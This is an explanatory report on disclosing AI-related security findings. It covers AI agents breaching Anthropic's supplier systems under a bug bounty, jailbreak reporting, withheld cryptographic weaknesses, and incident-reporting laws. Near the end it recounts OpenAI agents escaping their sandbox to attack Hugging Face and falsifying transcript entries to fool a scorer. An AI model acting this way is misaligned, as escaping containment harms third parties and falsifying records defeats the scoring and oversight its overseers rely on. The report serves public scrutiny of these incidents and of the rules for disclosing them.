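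Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s reporting, includes more of Anthropic's reply. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access that day. It also said it had told federal officials, switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

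Much of the coverage led with the 12-hour figure, including Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Anthropic says the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both can be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the suppliers' tools. An attacker would also need those extra days, but might not be caught during them.

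Neither company is a neutral source. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for security work. Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the *Post*'s invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a major problem, and that managing outside suppliers is hard for every company but Anthropic could have done better.

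The public learned Anthropic's side mainly from reporters. The company's *Security* page, which lists its posts on the subject, has no entry between 8 October and 2 December. Anthropic had published detailed accounts of its models' break-ins elsewhere that summer, so it would have been reasonable to expect a short postmortem of a break-in at its own offices.

### How bug bounties and safe harbours work

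In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and sets out what they may test and how. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it with steps to reproduce it. The company checks the report, fixes the flaw and pays the researcher, and the two agree on when to publish. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and pays only the first person to report a given flaw.

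HackerOne, whose platform hosts Anthropic's bounty, says anti-hacking laws are often so broad that even honest research may break them. Companies therefore usually offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a supplier whose software the researcher also entered could still sue, and a prosecutor could bring charges.

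The wording of the promise matters most when the company and the researcher disagree. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't. *Safe Harbor*, a model clause from the disclose.io project, also protects researchers who break the rules by accident. Anthropic's version is narrower, because it protects only research that Anthropic, in its "sole determination", considers a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The press accounts mention no threat to sue Cathedral, but under that wording Anthropic would decide whether Cathedral's research was protected.

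HackerOne points out that clear authorisation can also help the company, because under some privacy laws it may distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that must be reported. The systems held other people's contact details, so Anthropic could lose that benefit by arguing that Cathedral went beyond its permission.

### The points in dispute

| Point | Cathedral | Anthropic | What public documents can settle |
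|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | It worked under the bounty and followed good research practice | Cathedral did not fully follow the rules | Part of it, because the rules are public but vague about suppliers' software |
| Data viewed | The absolute minimum | Cathedral did not disclose everything it did | Very little without logs and Cathedral's original submission |
| Timing of publication | It reported privately first and kept the suppliers' names secret | No specific complaint in the press accounts | What the rules required, but not whether Anthropic gave its consent |
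| Severity | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral exaggerated the national security risk | The kinds of data exposed, but not how much or what an intruder could have reached next |

Anthropic's bounty rules of 7 May 2026 answer some of these questions, if they were still unchanged in October; Anthropic may change them at any time. They cover "our infrastructure and code", which doesn't clearly include a supplier's program that holds Anthropic's salary records. Anthropic evidently expects some reports about suppliers' programs, because it offers a discretionary $100 for flaws that a third party fixes with its help. But offering a reward for a report doesn't authorize the test, and Anthropic can't authorize one on a supplier's behalf. The bounty's separate list of systems open to testing may show whether Anthropic meant to include these programs.

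The rules on data are stricter than Cathedral's defence suggests. Researchers must not deliberately open messages or other data, must not keep any, and must report whatever they see. Opening even one Slack conversation to prove access would break the rules. Some of the messages Cathedral reached discussed advanced AI models, so a person or an agent had read enough to know the subject.

The word "inadvertently" is hard to apply to AI agents. A person who comes across a salary file by accident can close it, but an agent may have opened hundreds of files before anyone looks at its work. The rules require people to validate findings written by AI but don't address what an agent may read while producing them. A limit on how many records an agent can open before a person checks would be easy to write and to verify afterwards.

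Anthropic's most specific accusation is that Cathedral left some of its activity out of its report. An outside investigator could test this by comparing the report with the logs, without publishing any salaries, but so far the public has only the two companies' own accounts.

Under the May rules, researchers need Anthropic's written permission before telling the public or a third party that a flaw exists. Cathedral reported its findings in October, at most 26 days before the *Post*'s article. CERT/CC usually allows 45 days before disclosure. The supplier had confirmed a fix by 29 October. If it did so before the article appeared, the early publication probably put few people at risk, especially as Cathedral did not name the software. Naming it after the fix would have let other customers check their own records.

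The confirmation rule is open to criticism because, apart from a reference to HackerOne's general guidelines, it gives no date after which a researcher may publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic has set a new 30-day deadline for software makers, but the policy behind it "does not generally cover" flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. The company could apply the same deadline to itself, with the same extensions for difficult fixes.

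The severity of the break-in depends on what an attacker would want. Someone trying to copy Claude would need its weights, and nothing reported from Cathedral's draft suggests that its agents came close to accessing them. A foreign intelligence service, however, might find staff salaries and private discussions of unreleased models very useful. Stamos's judgment therefore seems fair, but neither side has publicly shown that such flaws can compromise a company's "infrastructure", which is Cathedral's larger claim.

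### Flaws in AI models

Cathedral exploited ordinary business software, which a supplier can fix. Bug bounties are less suited to flaws in how an AI model behaves. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but this usually only makes the behaviour rarer. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said it was widely recognised that all deployed models could be jailbroken "to some extent". The company was then expanding its payments for jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with a fix. Without one, the developer and the researcher have no obvious date for publication, and a published jailbreak may keep working.

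Models may also answer the same prompt differently each time. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not accept a report that a model had revealed credit card details once if nobody could reproduce it. This rule sensibly avoids paying for accidents, but it could miss rare failures that matter at scale. A failure in one of every 10,000 conversations would occur about 100 times in a million conversations, yet a researcher who saw it once would struggle to reproduce it.

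Many bounties exclude model behaviour. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main programme and asks researchers to email them to a separate address. Its page on voluntary commitments gives a different address for jailbreaks. HackerOne offers a second safe harbour for AI research, which covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but a company can adopt it without extending its bounty to model behaviour.

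The same flaw may also affect products from several companies. In November 2026 researchers at Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, the standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that makers had fixed the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, and each maker needed its own report, so a bounty at Anthropic would have helped little.

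The same difficulty arises when one jailbreak prompt works on competing models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to tell one another about significant risks and remedies, but a survey published in 2026 found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors.

Researchers who use AI to test other companies' security also create risks for the lab that made the model. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that researchers had used its models to exploit flaws at other companies, including AI developers, "at times in connection with authorized bug bounty programs", as Johnson (2026) reports in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*. A safe harbour offered by the company being tested would not necessarily protect the model's maker from a legal claim.

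### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In 2024, researchers including Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies extend safe harbours to good-faith research on their models. They worried about account bans as well as lawsuits, because a company can end a study of its model by closing the researcher's account. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research draws on this work. That safe harbour would have made little difference to Cathedral, which was testing business software and already had a conditional promise from Anthropic. HackerOne's advice on judging good faith jointly would have mattered more, because Anthropic could not have been the only judge of a dispute to which it was a party.

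*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed standard flaw reports with agreed rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of AI flaws, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected company. With agreed rules, Cathedral could have known in advance how far its agents were allowed to go inside a supplier's software. A coordinator could have kept a dated record of who knew what and made sure the supplier's other customers heard about the problem. CERT/CC already does this for conventional software, so Cathedral could have asked it for help without waiting for a new institution.

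In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working tool and compare 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

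FLARE-AI is meant to connect these systems rather than replace them. Its form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because sending such material may itself be illegal. The answers to the other two determine which questions follow. Only six of the form's up to 30 fields are compulsory.

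The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, so it has no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

There is still little evidence that the form works. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two people each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They came across ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. These trials tested whether people could fill in the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads more people to report flaws or companies to fix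 them sooner. A faster form could simply add to the backlog if nobody has time to read the reports.

FLARE-AI is much better suited to a jailbreak that works on four companies' models than to Cathedral's findings, but Cathedral could have used it to send one report to Anthropic and CERT/CC on the same day. That would have left an outside record of what Cathedral admitted to doing. Companies that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the researcher has published or is about to. Only two of the 12 systems included that question, and Anthropic's was not one of them. Asking it would have given Anthropic a chance to object to Cathedral's plans before the draft reached the *Post*.

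## The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The supplier whose software let Cathedral into Anthropic's systems had a fix before the end of October. A weakness in a widely used cryptographic algorithm takes far longer to deal with, because the fault is in the mathematics and every product that uses the algorithm has to change.

Anthropic published results about one kind of cryptography on 30 November 2026, with computer-checked proofs. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in other cryptography, which the internet relies on today. They did not name any algorithm, and they kept their methods secret.

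### The old cryptography and its replacement

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening, and the bank has to prove its identity with a digital signature. Both steps depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. The two most widely used families are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which hides a secret in calculations with points on a curve. P-256, one of the most common versions of elliptic-curve cryptography, uses numbers 256 bits long.

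A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so NIST has issued replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. These rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions that are easy to navigate with the key and very hard to navigate without it.

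Anthropic's November papers are about lattices, and so about the replacements. The December announcement is about the older cryptography.

### The lattice papers

One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice. The attack needs a quantum computer and works on lattices with extra algebraic structure. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use these lattices because the extra structure makes the schemes more efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind that an ordinary computer could run.

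The attack runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the number of steps it needs grows unusually slowly as the lattice gets larger. If breaking a lattice of size *n* took 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would square the number of steps, from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it took *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps instead, the same change would raise the number from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of only about 130,000.

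The real formula has a much larger exponent, which also grows with the number of components in the lattice. The attack does best as *n* grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical.

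The attack is useless for now, but it shows that an attacker can exploit the extra structure. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, but could not say whether those improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level their systems can support, and make algorithms easy to swap. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

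Anthropic had shown the results to several of the new panel's 21 members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and had also told the US government in advance. The panel published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

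Anthropic wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check establishes whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the theorem states what was intended. After Anthropic published two earlier attacks in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that Lean proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement". The panel also determined how much the attack would cost against real products, which most users care about more.

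### The December announcement

The public first heard of the other weaknesses from the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

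In a separate notice that day, NSA (2026) described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems" and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Reuters could not reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both messages could be true if an attack is real but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out.

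Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies endorsed the government's call the same day. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs. In their joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the labs say their researchers separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses have always existed, are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also say they will not publish their methods or exact discovery dates.

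| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The mathematics behind the new standards | Some of the older cryptography now in use |
| Told first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| Said to be safe | ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their present sizes, and unstructured lattices | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Published | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | A one-page statement |
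| Advice to users | Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography | Speed it up |

With an ordinary software flaw, the finder tells the maker first. No single company makes an algorithm such as P-256, and the closest equivalent for civilian cryptography is NIST, which sets the standards. It is unclear how much NIST knew. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of 3 December seems to cover only the lattice papers. NSA certainly knew, and it breaks codes as well as protecting them.

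### Reasons for keeping the findings secret

The best argument for secrecy is that replacing cryptography takes years. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days before it publishes a software flaw, and Anthropic will soon allow 30 days for serious ones. But even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027. US agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Some devices will never get an update, because manufacturers build the algorithm into the hardware.

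The labs also can't take back a method once they have published it. That is largely true of software flaws too, but a software fix protects everyone who installs it, whereas nobody can re-encrypt a message that a spy copied last year. If the labs published a practical method, anyone with enough computing power could start decrypting the traffic they had stored.

Even naming a weak algorithm might help an attacker decide where to direct an AI model. CERT/CC advises against partial disclosure of software flaws for the same reason.

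It is unclear how long secrecy will work. The labs acknowledge in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published after the statement. The story also reports that Anthropic has held back cryptography research since October, which suggests the company had found something by then. A lab 90 days behind might repeat an October discovery by the end of January 2027, months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish protecting their own systems.

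The statement also leaves open whether the two labs found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third lab could probably find them too. If not, there may be more weaknesses that neither lab has found.

Few independent cryptographers have publicly defended the secrecy, but that is weak evidence against it. As the cybersecurity expert Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to silence and risk losing access if they speak. The labs cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her view supports doing the research but doesn't address whether to publish it.

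Green had welcomed public codebreaking by AI in July. He wrote that, with the world already changing its cryptography, "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. This work was safer to publish because neither attack affected any system in production.

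### Reasons for saying more

Users can't rank their risks from the joint statement because it doesn't identify which algorithms are weak. A hospital might use P-256 for its patient portal and RSA for its archive, with enough staff to replace only one of the two algorithms this winter. The portal should probably come first if P-256 is the weak one, and a larger curve might do as a stopgap, but the archive may be more urgent if the weakness is in RSA.

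Experts tried to infer the withheld weaknesses from NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) the same day. NSA had told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones. By implication, this included P-256, but NSA had not asked them to look for RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA might be acceptable for a while.

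His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Matishak and Martin note that NSA did not call the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them are approved for US national security systems. The list may therefore just restate existing policy. Valsorda also noticed that NSA now accepts combining a 256-bit curve with ML-KEM, which it had previously advised against. This suggests NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the weak algorithm.

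Others gave different advice:

- Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, noted that Prince went from "do not ignore this" to telling people to follow NSA's guidelines.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.
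- Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

Schneier's caveat matters because cryptographers may call P-256 broken if someone finds an attack substantially faster than the best publicly known one, even if it is still too slow to use. The best known attack takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would qualify, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run it. The same machine would need two weeks to run an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps. Neither the labs nor the government has said whether the weaknesses are closer to the first case or the second.

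Rumours also moved the price of bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. The price fell sharply after the government's warning. The Rupture Brief reported that it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain the same afternoon. The labs had not said whether bitcoin's mathematics was affected, and anyone who knew could have profited from it.

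Soghoian mainly worries that panic will lead to hasty upgrades, which can take important systems offline. He compares the situation to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Others were calmer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they had no more access to the findings than the people who were panicking.

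The case for secrecy is much stronger for the attack methods than for the names of the algorithms. A method is far more useful to attackers than to users, who can do little with it except confirm that it works. An algorithm's name is useful to both. NSA's guidance had already led experts to suspect particular algorithms, so secrecy probably protected the names less than the labs and officials hoped, while users still had to guess. But if Valsorda guessed wrong, some users are now replacing the wrong algorithm first.

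### NSA's control over later research

Geo News reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The NSA had also shared proposed rules with AI companies. Under these rules, people doing sensitive cryptography work in the industry would need government security clearances, commercial users of AI would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. It was unclear whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

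Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also asks who found the weaknesses first. If NSA already knew of them, it had left the public exposed, but only people with access to classified information can say whether it knew.

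Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the pause in their joint statement, although the *New York Times* had reported it two days earlier. This makes it rather odd that they cited Goldwasser's warning against slowing legitimate research after they had stopped some of their own. They may have been signalling disagreement with the NSA, but people who read only the statement would not have known there was anything to disagree about.

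The proposed rules could also make disclosures like the lattice papers harder. Anthropic let outside cryptographers examine those results for two weeks before publication. Some non-American cryptographers now fear that the US government could classify their work and forbid them to see it, one of Reuters' sources said. By contrast, the review group had asked labs to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Unsuccessful attacks give people a reason to trust the systems that survived.

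### Checking a finding without revealing the method

An outsider who wants more than the labs' word has several options.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security rather than something criminals could use.

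This is useful evidence that the labs did not invent or badly misunderstand their result. But the NCSC had learned of the result from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had reproduced it. The public also has to trust that an intelligence agency has no reason to hide how serious the result is.

The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice results could serve on a panel that reviews this method under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR assessed Anthropic's risks from material it could not publish. They would study the method in private and publish only whether it works, whether it affects key sizes in common use and roughly what it costs to run. Those answers would help the hospital without teaching an attacker the method. The labs have not announced any such panel.

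Each lab could make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a hash of its finding now, then release the finding once the danger had passed, as Anthropic does for unfixed software flaws in Project Glasswing. The lab would need to add a long random number to the finding before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short text, such as "P-256 is weak", and check whether its hash matched.

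If both labs released their files, the public could see whether they had found the same weaknesses. But a hash would not prove either finding correct or force a lab to release its file, and neither lab announced one in this case.

A **zero-knowledge proof** is a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Goldwasser was one of its inventors. In a simple version, the checker asks a series of random questions that only someone with the secret knowledge can reliably answer. If a bluffer has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting 20 right in a row is less than one in a million.

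If the attack is practical, a simpler test would be enough. An outsider creates a new key pair, keeps the private key, and gives the lab the public key and a message to sign. If the lab returns a valid signature, it has broken the key, and the outsider learns nothing about how. Green similarly noted that Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of HAWK was easy for others to check because it took only a few hours.

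If the attack would take years to run, the lab could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid Lean proof of a particular theorem. This could take a lot of computing, and people would still need to see the theorem to judge what it meant. The theorem would name the algorithm and the resources the attack needs, so this method could keep the technique secret but not the facts that users most want to know. The labs have announced neither kind of demonstration.

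| Check | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Yes, NIST | Yes, the NCSC |
| Outside panel | Yes, before publication | None announced |
| Commitment | Unnecessary after full publication | None announced |
| Zero-knowledge proof or signing test | Unnecessary after full publication | None announced |

The commitment would have been the easiest to add on 5 December, since a hash takes seconds to compute and would not have helped attackers. A panel would have helped users more, but NSA would probably have had to approve what the panel published.

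## Legal duties and proposed norms for disclosing AI-enabled cyber incidents

Labs have mostly decided for themselves when to publish accounts of incidents. California and the EU already require some reports about AI incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But these laws mostly cover very severe harm, and the reports go to governments rather than victims or the public.

### The main reporting duties

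The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and, according to a note in its current text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

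In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents under the AI Act. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The act requires reports "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

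Two US cybersecurity rules are also relevant, though neither is about AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, requires listed companies to tell investors about important cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers companies in sectors such as energy and finance, but its deadlines apply only once an implementing rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA is in effect.

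| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers to California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The same as in California | 72 hours from a decision that an incident has occurred, or from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | A yearly summary without names, from 2028 |
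| EU AI Act and its code | Developers of the most capable models to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing automatically |
| SEC rule | Listed companies to investors | A cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days from deciding that it matters | The report itself |
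| CIRCIA | Critical-infrastructure companies to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Anonymised findings |

A critical safety incident, in both states, is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
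- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. New York's original definition had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but amendments replaced it with California's.

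New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and a developer can't postpone it by delaying a formal decision about whether an incident qualifies. Both states require all frontier developers to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal for these larger companies on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

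Members of the public can also report incidents to both states, but the state offices are only required to review developers' reports. This is a weakness because outsiders often notice what a company has missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

After the first report, the EU's code requires more than the US laws do. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, developers must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause. Developers must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

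A separate EU duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. It has formally applied since August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that amendments postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

None of the AI laws requires a lab to tell the victim. Data-breach laws usually require the company that held people's data to warn them, so Hugging Face might have to notify its users. But SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI, whose agents broke in, to notify Hugging Face. The SEC rule covers harm to a listed company's own systems or data, so it wouldn't apply to a lab whose agents attacked only someone else.

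### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

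KQED's point about harm is right for three of the four categories. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. But the exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED implies. It applies only to the category about deception, and only when a developer designed the test to make a model deceive it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to make models deceive OpenAI.

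One could therefore argue that the attack qualified. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, and METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts to fool the scorer. But exploiting a flaw in Artifactory isn't obviously deception, and an automatic scorer isn't clearly part of a developer's monitoring. The falsified entries were also small experiments. Even if a court accepted that the agents had deceived OpenAI, it would still have to find a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. California's conclusion is defensible, but not because of the exclusion that KQED cites.

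On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

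OpenAI's definition would have a larger effect than its request about training. SB 53 does not require a model to be on sale, and its report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle to incidents being reportable was the amount of harm. Under the new definition, the Hugging Face attack would clearly have been reportable. The Medicare breach, in which a model opened non-public files, probably would have been too. The wiki incident might not have been, because agents mostly posted on a public site. The 19 July attack on OpenAI's own cloud would not have been, because OpenAI isn't a third party to itself.

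State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the attack that he still thought the law was strong. Pho reports that by September he was saying Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable to SB 53. It treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors' later jobs show how small this field is. One writer has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

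### The EU's disputed reach

European law comes closer to covering the attack. The AI Act lists the harms that make an incident serious, including death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The Act does not mention break-ins by name, but the code does and sets a five-day limit for reporting them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

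One reason for doubt is that the act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, but the research prototype, which accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents, was not. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that it owed no report. That would be odd, because the models a lab is still testing are usually the ones it understands least.

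OpenAI seems to have interpreted its duties differently from case to case. It filed one serious-incident report that the act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

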